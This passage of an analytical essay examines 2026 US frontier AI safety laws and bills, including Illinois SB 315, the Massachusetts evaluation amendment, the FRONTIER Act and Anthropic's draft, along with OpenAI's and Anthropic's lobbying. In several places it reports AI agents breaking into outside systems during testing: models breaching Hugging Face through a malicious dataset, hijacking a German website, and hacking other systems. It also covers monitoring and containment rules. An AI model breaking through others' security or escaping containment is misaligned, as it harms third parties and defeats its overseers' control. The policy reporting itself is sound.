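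The incident rules closely follow New York's, including the 72-hour deadline, which starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.

A company can be fined for missing an audit, filing a report late or violating its own framework, but only the attorney general can seek the fine. The maximum of $3 million is less than 0.005% of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised that May, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Bad publicity from a critical audit would probably worry a large company more. The law gives victims no new right to sue over violations, but it preserves their existing claims, including the negligence claims that SB 3444 would have barred.

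The audit law is also stricter than SB 3444 about letting developers follow other governments' rules instead. A developer may follow a federal law or guidance document in place of the Illinois act only if the federal rules require equivalent incident reports and independent audits, and signing the EU's code does not exempt a developer from the act.

### Auditors without a standard

TechNet, a trade association that includes Google, objected to the audits the day before the Senate vote. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reported that the technology industry, except for OpenAI and Anthropic, lobbied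 fiercely against the bill.

TechNet had a point. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover how to gather evidence and avoid conflicts of interest, but not how to judge whether a company has properly applied its precautions against biological weapons. The act also doesn't assign any agency to license auditors. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether a developer had "substantially complied" with a vague promise.

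But the objection applies less to this law than to a stricter one, because an auditor in Illinois does not have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Companies can make the audits less subjective by writing clearer frameworks, although a vague framework is harder to violate. National standards would help, but waiting for them would have left developers' compliance unchecked for an unknown period.

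Wisor, who helped shape SB 315, raised the opposite problem, that a company could pass its audit even if its model was dangerous. He called the law "a huge step forward" and wanted the next law to require outside evaluation of the risks themselves. A later Massachusetts bill would require evaluations more often than Illinois requires audits. The law firm Akerman considered SB 315 "intentionally modest".

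### Reading the reversal

Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that the company may have "seen which way the wind is blowing". The dates support this. By May, Bullock had called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill of all time, OpenAI's main rival had attacked it, and its sponsor had nearly given up on the shield. OpenAI had very little to lose by disowning the shield at that point, so its testimony is poor evidence of how it would treat one that could pass. Its statement to Congress in early June that a federal law should not contain "blanket safe harbors" is somewhat better evidence, because the terms of that law were still undecided.

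OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 deserves more credit because it came before either chamber had voted, when the bill required audits that a major trade association opposed. Companies had endorsed SB 53 and the RAISE Act only after legislators removed the audits. But OpenAI was not taking a great risk, since a Senate committee had recommended the new text 13–0 that same week.

The bill also gave OpenAI similar rules in several places, which it had wanted for a year. In April, Niedermeyer had told a Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could together set a "de facto national direction of travel". Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A company that wants uniform rules could support SB 3444 in April and SB 315 in May without changing its main aim, because both built on frameworks like those other governments already accepted.

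Both bills also let the developer decide what its framework promised. OpenAI moved from supporting a bill with no outside check to supporting one with a yearly check on whether it keeps its promises, which is a real concession. SB 3261 would have gone further by letting the state challenge the promises themselves. Anthropic supported that power in April but had endorsed a bill without it by mid-May.

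## OpenAI's call for mandatory rules and the Massachusetts bill, 2026

On 15 July 2026, nine days after Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law, OpenAI proposed that other states copy it and add little else. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called three elements essential: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond these and wrote that states should not have to conduct "highly technical reviews", because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. Congress could later adopt what the states had agreed on, an approach OpenAI had proposed in June as "reverse federalism".

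Nine days later, the Massachusetts Senate voted to require technical reviews of frontier models. During those nine days, OpenAI had to explain why its models had attacked another company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the week of Lehane's post, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. The agent had got in through a malicious dataset and taken tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that by 21 July OpenAI had identified the models as its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for an evaluation.

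The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted, citing Politico, that California law did not require disclosure of the break-in. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and computer break-ins rarely do. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose such hacks.

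OpenAI changed its own practices before it asked for any change in the law. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI now required automated monitors to cover all such training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. If a monitor found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to confirm it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they were expected to pause the activity.

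Three days later, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

This was a real change of direction, because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and that bill would also have imposed duties on developers before they released a model. But the new request was narrow. It matched the Hugging Face incident almost exactly, and the monitoring duty would not have covered a test in which a model helped to design a pathogen. The request also reached legislators in the last days of their session, when they had little time to act on it. Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors,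 still welcomed it. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is new to policymakers, so it helped to have OpenAI say so.

### The post of 9 September

OpenAI made its broadest request in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that AI which speeds up AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked for:

- mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, including common tests, independent assessments, security requirements and incident reports;
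- a duty to monitor models for misaligned behaviour, meaning that a model pursues a goal in ways that violate its developer's or user's intentions;
- a duty to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model breaks through during development or testing, if the model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information;
- shared safety thresholds, which governments would establish, for when development should slow or stop;
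- voluntary industry standards in the meantime, and compatible international standards.

He wanted the national rules to cover only the few well-resourced frontier laboratories and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December.

The post left out most of what would make such rules enforceable. Lehane endorsed no federal bill by name, proposed no fines, and did not say who could order a company to stop if it crossed a threshold. In 2023 Sam Altman had proposed a licensing agency for this. Lehane came closer to an answer when he told the Guardian, The Next Web reported, that a national law should include a pause mechanism. The September post also did not mention liability or whether federal rules should override state laws, both of which OpenAI had addressed in June.

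The proposed notice duty would inform only the victim. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials had known for weeks without making it public. Under the proposed duty, OpenAI would probably have had to tell the site's owner promptly, but could still have kept the incident from everyone else. Lehane supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, and wrote that OpenAI was still working out which ones should count.

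### Four endorsements in California

The September post also endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature. The table follows Lehane's descriptions and gives each bill's status on the day of the post.

| Bill | Purpose | Who has the new duties | Status on 9 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | A process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks | Organisations seeking designation | Signed that day |
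| AB 1405 | Registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors | Auditors | Signed that day |
| SB 1119 | Age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI | Awaiting Newsom's decision |
| AB 1864 | Compliance with federal screening standards for synthetic DNA | Companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it | Awaiting Newsom's decision |

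Three of the four bills put their main duties on parties other than frontier developers. SB 1119 is the exception, but OpenAI had already built much of what it requires. In its letter of 28 August, OpenAI told Newsom that ChatGPT for Teens had stronger default protections and parental controls. It also praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory", a feature of its product.

OpenAI risked very little by supporting the bills because it endorsed them so late. Its letter on SB 1119 came three days before the Assembly's vote, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026). It formally endorsed the other three only when they needed nothing but Newsom's signature, and he signed two of them within hours. The bills still matter, because a stricter law would need registered auditors and designated evaluators, and TechNet had objected to the Illinois audits partly because no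 such system existed.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills, and wrote that it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He did not say which bills, or whether OpenAI had opposed them or stayed silent. The jump in capabilities is a plausible reason, since OpenAI had concluded in August that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its own framework.

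His account of earlier laws is less candid. He wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. That is true of the Illinois bill, which the company endorsed before either chamber voted. It praised New York's law only after Hochul had negotiated the removal of its release ban. It registered no position on SB 53, asked Newsom for another way to comply, and expressed approval after he signed the bill. When OpenAI made a similar claim in August, Calvin called it "a little funny".

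Some journalists instead overstated OpenAI's opposition to SB 53. Engadget wrote that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill OpenAI opposed that year was SB 1047. The Next Web, citing Politico, wrote that OpenAI had "once opposed" SB 53, but the only active opposition it described was to SB 1047. It said OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it.

Lehane wrote that OpenAI had supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation. This is true but leaves out the main dispute, which was over independent evaluations. The legislation also required these, and OpenAI had spent August urging lawmakers to follow Illinois, which does not require them.

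### How the Massachusetts bill acquired evaluations

Senator Barry Finegold filed the first version of his bill in January 2025. That October, soon after Newsom signed California's SB 53, a committee redrafted the bill as a near-copy of that law. The redraft, Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), used California's thresholds, reporting deadlines and maximum fine. It required large developers to disclose how far they had involved outside evaluators, but not to hire any.

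In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate attached rules on frontier models to an economic development package that also dealt with housing, electric scooters and happy hour. The committee's version required safety frameworks and let the attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. During the floor debate, senators adopted Amendment 471, which added audits and evaluations, according to the Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). The amendment required evaluations every four months, while the committee's version had required none. The Senate passed the package just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

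The amendment (Massachusetts Senate, 2026) gives large frontier developers three new duties. Each must publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering its released models and any materially more capable model it uses internally. The report must include enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a conclusion about the danger similar to the developer's. Each developer must also hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with most of the law. The audit terms are very close to those in Illinois but take effect a year earlier, in January 2027.

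The third duty is the new one. At least every 120 days, a developer must have outsiders evaluate its models for each category of catastrophic risk. The evaluators can see unredacted documents, use the company's most capable models and put questions to its staff. They must:

- make their own assessment of each risk, taking the company's safeguards into account;
- judge how far the models could automate AI research, and whether this adds to the danger;
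- review the company's latest risk report, including whether its redactions are justified, and state whether they disagree with it.

The evaluators publish their own report within 30 days of giving it to the company, whereas in Illinois the developer publishes the auditor's findings.

The amendment does not require companies to act on evaluators' findings, and Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, confirmed that the state could not use them to halt development. Pressure to act would have to come from customers, investors, journalists and other governments.

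The schedule also has problems. Evaluations begin in January 2027, but the attorney general has a year after the act takes effect to develop a plan that includes standards for evaluators. The first evaluation might even be due before the first risk report it is supposed to review. After that, a company would need about three evaluations a year but only two new risk reports, so some evaluators would review a report that others had already examined, though they would still have newer models to test.

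Companies would normally choose and pay their evaluators, as they do their auditors in Illinois. To limit this conflict of interest, the amendment would require evaluators to disclose their funding and their other work for the company to the attorney general. The attorney general could also rate evaluators and, if legislators provide the money, arrange public or pooled funding for them.

### Car inspections and dismantled engines

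Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", as Ryan reported. Its state policy head, Cesar Fernandez, wrote after the Senate vote that the bill raised safety standards "while ensuring that innovation is able to continue". OpenAI and Google opposed the AI provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, a summary of reporting by The Information. The summary gave no reason for Google's opposition. Two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sided with Anthropic.

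OpenAI argued that frequent evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the dangers lawmakers feared. But the amendment doesn't require companies to finish an evaluation before releasing a model. Its deadlines are set by the calendar, so a company could release a model the day after an evaluation ended and have nearly four months before the next was due. Evaluations could still cause some delay, because they would take up the time of specialists who also prepare releases.

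Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He compared the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. His concern about the burden was reasonable, because testing a model for several kinds of catastrophe takes far more work than checking records, and few organisations can do it well.

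Comparing the Illinois audits to car inspections makes the law look stricter than it is. A car inspector applies the state's standard, while an Illinois auditor mostly checks whether the company followed its own safety plan. A company could therefore pass even if its plan left out an essential safeguard.

Fowler also said that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". In letters to lawmakers in August, OpenAI's policy executives warned of "fragmented oversight". The Massachusetts and Illinois laws would differ but not conflict. Massachusetts would require an audit much like the Illinois one and add evaluations, so a company that complied with Massachusetts's law would have done most of the work to comply with Illinois's. OpenAI is really objecting to one state requiring more than the others.

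Lehane's July post makes the best argument for OpenAI's side, which is about expertise. Some of the knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help build a weapon is classified, and a private evaluator hired under state law might never see it. The federal government can combine that knowledge with access to the models. But Lehane's objection to states conducting technical reviews fits this bill poorly, since private evaluators would do the testing and the attorney general would only help decide who was qualified. In September, he also endorsed SB 813 because California could "help establish the rules of the road" for independent assessment while Congress failed to act. As he described it, SB 813 creates a list of qualified assessors, whereas the Massachusetts bill would require companies to hire one.

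OpenAI had at least accepted outside testing in principle at the federal level, in June and again in September. That makes its preference for a single national rule more believable than it was in 2025, when it offered only voluntary testing. But that preference is hard to reconcile with Lehane's promise in the September post to support serious proposals that "materially raise the safety bar", even if OpenAI would have designed them differently. The Massachusetts evaluations meet that description, and Congress had passed nothing to replace them.

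Anthropic had more to lose by supporting the bill than by endorsing SB 53, because the evaluations would require it to do something new and might embarrass it. On the day of Lehane's post, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case of one of its models hacking an outside system during testing. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a critical report from an evaluator could cost them money. But Anthropic might expect to compare well with its rivals in such reports, in which case the bill could help its business. The bill also does not fully address Anthropic's own 2024 criticism of disclosure laws, that a careless developer would face nothing worse than public disapproval.

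### Still in conference

The House had passed its version of the economic development package on 8 July by 148–2, with no rules on frontier models. Six legislators, three from each chamber, have been negotiating a common text since 30 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Finegold is one of them. They could keep the evaluations, drop all the AI provisions, or settle on the audits alone, which is roughly what OpenAI asked for.

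Healy (2026) explained in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new rules let legislators hold formal votes on such bills after 31 July. The final deadline is 5 January 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills expire. On 3 December the package was still unresolved. Aaron Michlewitz, the House's chief negotiator, said that lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills then in conference, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic.

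Governor Maura Healey must also agree. She did not include AI safeguards in her original package, and she has been trying to attract AI companies to the state. In September she called for federal rules, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026). That position would allow her either to sign a state law or to wait for Congress.

### Whether stricter rules would protect OpenAI

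Critics suspected that OpenAI had begun supporting regulation to hold back competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes OpenAI wanted in SB 53 could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would have to pay for monitoring technology, specialist staff and review committees. He added that the rules might still be necessary. His criticism did not serve his own company, which could plausibly gain from a monitoring requirement.

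The exemptions weaken his argument. SB 53's main duties do not apply to companies below its revenue threshold, and even its lighter ones apply only to companies that train frontier models. Most startups build on another company's model, so they would pay nothing. His argument is stronger for a new company that has raised billions and trains its own frontier model, but that company can afford some monitoring. The effect would depend largely on whether California applied the new duty to every frontier developer or only to large ones, which the published request did not specify.

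OpenAI's figures also suggest that monitoring is a poor barrier to entry. The company estimated that monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they watch. This cost grows with use, so a rival that ran a tenth as many monitored tests would pay roughly a tenth as much. Much of the engineering for secure test environments, however, costs the same for a small laboratory as for a large one. OpenAI wrote that this work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar amount.

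The more plausible targets are OpenAI's large competitors. By 21 August OpenAI had already paid for much of what it asked California to require, so an amendment would have cost it little more but might have cost Meta or xAI a lot. Such an amendment would appeal both to a company trying to raise its rivals' costs and to one that had slowed down for safety and feared losing its lead. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web gave the second explanation, saying that only the leaders are in a position to ease off and asking, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

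The Massachusetts bill helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations, because OpenAI did not already meet the proposed duty. Frequent evaluations would be expensive, would apply to all its main competitors and would spare small companies. They should have appealed to a company that wanted regulation as a moat, and also to one that mainly wanted to slow a dangerous race. OpenAI instead asked lawmakers to adopt the cheaper Illinois rule, which fits a wish for uniform and manageable obligations better than it fits either of those motives. The moat theory is easier to apply to Anthropic, which supported the expensive version, but a company that meant what it said about the danger would be expected to support it too.

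## The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own draft federal bill, 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, hours before the Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent evaluations of frontier models. The federal bill would have overridden that requirement. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* gives its number as H.R. 9925. The bill grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act draft. They had spent seven weeks revising the draft in response to comments, according to a press release republished by Capitol Releases.

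Washington had become more receptive to such a bill. Bullock traced the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Until then, Trump administration officials had mostly dismissed the national security risks of AI.

Anthropic then wrote its own federal bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Safety advocates who had often sided with the company were angry because the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on most of the points they cared about.

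### What the July bill required

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It sorts their developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
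| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed evaluator |

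The revenue threshold for large developers is much lower than the $500 million a year in the state laws, so the bill would cover more companies. But a lab that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would still be exempt from the framework and audit requirements.

The bill is also stricter than the state laws on reporting incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that the June draft had allowed 15 days for a report. Three of the four kinds of incident in the July bill require no harm. A company would have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control over a model, whereas California counts these only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. After that incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker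 pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. Companies that broke the disclosure or evaluation rules could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The evaluators, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would judge whether a very large developer's framework and precautions were adequate. Each would need a licence from the Under Secretary, and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain its methods to get one. The developer would choose a licensed evaluator. An evaluator could lose its licence if it approved a model with inadequate precautions or if its methods became obsolete.

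Evaluators would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to respond to any recommended correction, and the evaluator another seven to say whether the response was good enough. The bill doesn't expressly fine a developer for rejecting a recommendation, though the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the bill for licensing evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because the methods could then change with the technology.

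The bill also protects licensed evaluators, but not developers, from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. A careless evaluator could lose its licence but would not owe victims damages.

The standard that evaluators would apply is odd. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do, the natural reading is that a model passes when

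B > pH.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so that pH is $10 billion, and an expected benefit of $15 billion. The model meets the standard because its expected benefit exceeds pH. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $5 billion, but the developer could leave it out and still meet the standard. The duty of reasonable care in SB 1047 would probably have required the safeguard.

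### An order without a court

The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state has enacted a full blocking power like this for frontier models.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary judgment. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. It could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would have to show adequate evidence. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

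Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A company might therefore have to withdraw its main product for six weeks before a judge could consider whether the danger was real. Even then, the court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

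The same section would also bar any federal official, including the President, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### The retreat from preemption

The June draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. The July bill's ban has no end date but covers only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and decide which AI systems their own agencies buy. Their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. In a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised the bill for replacing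 a patchwork of state rules with uniform ones.

But the bill would have overridden state laws as soon as it took effect, while developers would have had a year to publish their federal frameworks. The evaluations would have started later still, up to a year after the first suitable evaluator got its licence. One endorser, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, asked the sponsors to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

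Other safety groups wanted the override of state law removed. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with Encode, Consumer Reports and many others. They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The July bill met the demand for evaluations and partly met the demand for standards, but it did not meet the demand for a minimum that states could exceed.

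Trahan later revised the bill, and by 4 December it no longer overrode stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It still relied on independent evaluators and contained no binding federal safety standards. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not formally joined the new version. The bill may have lost its lead Republican, at least for now, because it dropped preemption.

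### What the other companies said about it

OpenAI supported much of the July bill's contents without naming the bill. The bill's independent assessments, incident reports and focus on the largest laboratories match Lehane's September post, and its yearly audits match what OpenAI proposed to Congress in June.

But the post had left open who should be able to stop a model and what should happen to state laws. The July bill gave the Secretary of Commerce the power to block models, and it would have overridden state laws before the federal rules were ready. In June, OpenAI had wanted the federal rules to be ready first. Endorsing the bill by name would have required the company to take a side on both questions, or at least to list its objections.

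Google, Meta and xAI have no known public position on the FRONTIER Act, although Google, Meta and xAI's parent company signed the White House's voluntary accord in September. They had little need to take a position on the bill, because it was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Two weeks later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

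### From Anthropic's framework to its draft

Anthropic had published its own federal proposal in June, the most demanding from any frontier developer that year. "It is time to go beyond transparency", the company wrote (Quartz, 2026). It wanted independent evaluation, a way to block dangerous releases, and narrow limits on any override of state laws.

TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the proposal as an attempt to set the terms of a debate that was proceeding without the company. At the time, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares to the public.

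Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the October draft translates this framework into legislative language. The table compares the draft with the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The account of Anthropic's draft comes mainly from *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

| Question | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
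|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate a company? | Organisations with a federal licence | Organisations that certify themselves |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The developer |
| What counts as catastrophic? | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same threshold |
| Who can block a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
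| How much does the court defer to the department? | It overturns a final order only if arbitrary or unlawful | Not at all |
| Must the decision-maker weigh the harm a block would do? | Not for an emergency order | Yes |
| Does it override state laws on frontier safety? | Yes, on disclosure, outside checks and incident reports | Yes, on much the same subjects |
| Can states suspend a model because of catastrophic risk? | Not expressly barred | No |
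| Can officials update the standards? | Yes, for frameworks and evaluators | No, neither for evaluators nor for what counts as safe |
| Company security | The framework must cover protection of model weights | Stronger provisions |
| A model escaping containment | The company reports it within 72 hours | Specific provisions for handling it |
| Automated AI research | No specific provision | Specific provisions |

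Hashim, the editor of Transformer and the draft's sharpest critic in print, considered the provisions in the last three rows meaningful improvements on the FRONTIER Act. They address dangers that arise inside a company before it releases anything, which is where the summer's worst incidents began. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to examine a company's internal use of its models, but it doesn't specifically address AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would have to obey these provisions of its draft too, so the draft would not only lighten the company's own burden.

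### Evaluators who license themselves

Anthropic's draft, like the FRONTIER Act, would require outsiders to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Without a licence or a standard, almost anyone could offer these assessments. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He had made a similar criticism of Illinois's audit law.

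Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose their own evaluators, so this conflict of interest would remain. But an evaluator that approved a dangerous model to keep a client might lose its licence and therefore all its other clients. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would mainly risk its reputation.

Anthropic had supported stricter terms in the Massachusetts bill, which would have the state's attorney general develop standards for evaluators and perhaps rate them. Anthropic's federal draft would probably have overridden those provisions and put nothing similar in their place.

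The lack of standards would also make it harder to block a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, pointed out that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information inside a lab. The Commerce Department would then have to prove its case against a company with evidence from an evaluator the company had picked.

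### Who should have to go first

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to bring a detailed case to a federal court, separate from anything the evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.

Nathan Calvin, now at Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He objected that the court would have no matching instruction to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model alone. This slightly overstates the imbalance, since the department would have to describe the danger to bring a case. But even if a judge accepted that a model was dangerous, the clause would still invite them to refuse an order because of the harm to the company.

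Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace or chemical hazards, and agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use the power.

The comparison with workplaces is fair, because American safety inspectors generally cannot close a dangerous workplace themselves, and the government has to ask a court. Mowshowitz answered that even then, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He also argued that workplace accidents are ordinary harms, which a government can weigh against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He thought the government should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards.

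The disagreement depends mostly on how far one trusts the government. Let q be the share of orders that are justified, h the expected harm from each day's delay when an order is justified, and c the daily cost of an order that is mistaken or abusive. Acting before a court has ruled is better when

qh > (1 − q)c.

Suppose each day of delay carries a 0.1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, so h is $200 million, and suppose c is $50 million. With these invented figures, the government should act first if more than one in five of its orders are justified. Mowshowitz would then be right about an administration that was honest but usually wrong, and Anthropic would be right about one that used nine in ten of its orders as pretexts.

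Speed matters as much as trust, because both kinds of harm grow with every day before a ruling. If a court could decide within two days, it would matter much less who acted first. Neither text makes full use of fast court review. The FRONTIER Act bars court review for up to 45 days, and Anthropic's draft requires a detailed case before any action is taken. A government order that lapsed unless a judge confirmed it within a week would answer most of both sides' objections.

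### State laws and a bill that cannot change

Anthropic's draft overrides state frontier safety laws in much the same way as the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and it also leaves child safety laws in place. It goes further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

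The draft also gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards later. With state laws gone, only Congress could respond to a new danger. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, said that anyone who overrides many state laws should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Hashim found the omission indefensible given that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had recently said AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027.

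It also fits badly with Anthropic's earlier positions. In 2024 the company told Newsom that more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, and in 2025 it wanted California's regulators to be able to update the rules in SB 53. The October draft would have barred states from writing many of those stricter rules and left federal officials unable to write them.

Cimino conceded the most on state laws. He said the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He added that the draft already preserved state laws on whistleblowers and liability, and that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states entirely free.

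Two parts of Cimino's defence are weaker. He said that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted overriding state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. But in June 2025 Amodei accepted that a federal disclosure standard could replace state disclosure rules, even though Anthropic had said in 2024 that disclosure alone was not enough. Cimino also cited nuclear power and high-risk medical devices as fields where federal law overrides state law. In both, a federal agency must approve the plant or device before anyone can use it. Anthropic's draft would have limited states in the same way without requiring the federal approval that justifies those limits.

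In December Amodei said that the draft had gone too far on state laws and that he had not read it. The draft is therefore poor evidence of his personal views, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic was asking for. Legislators deal with a company's lobbyists far more often than with its chief executive, and the congressional offices that received the draft had good reason to treat it as the company's position. Amodei said this about six weeks after the leak, when the draft was no longer helping Anthropic.

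### The catastrophe threshold

Mowshowitz also thought the threshold was too high, at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below it, even though a model had defeated another company's security without being told to. Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the threshold from California law, that it did not protect companies from liability, and that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

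This criticism applies equally to Anthropic and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, who used the same figures. A lower threshold would matter most for blocking orders. The FRONTIER Act already avoids the problem for incident reports, because it counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is harmed.

### Opening bids

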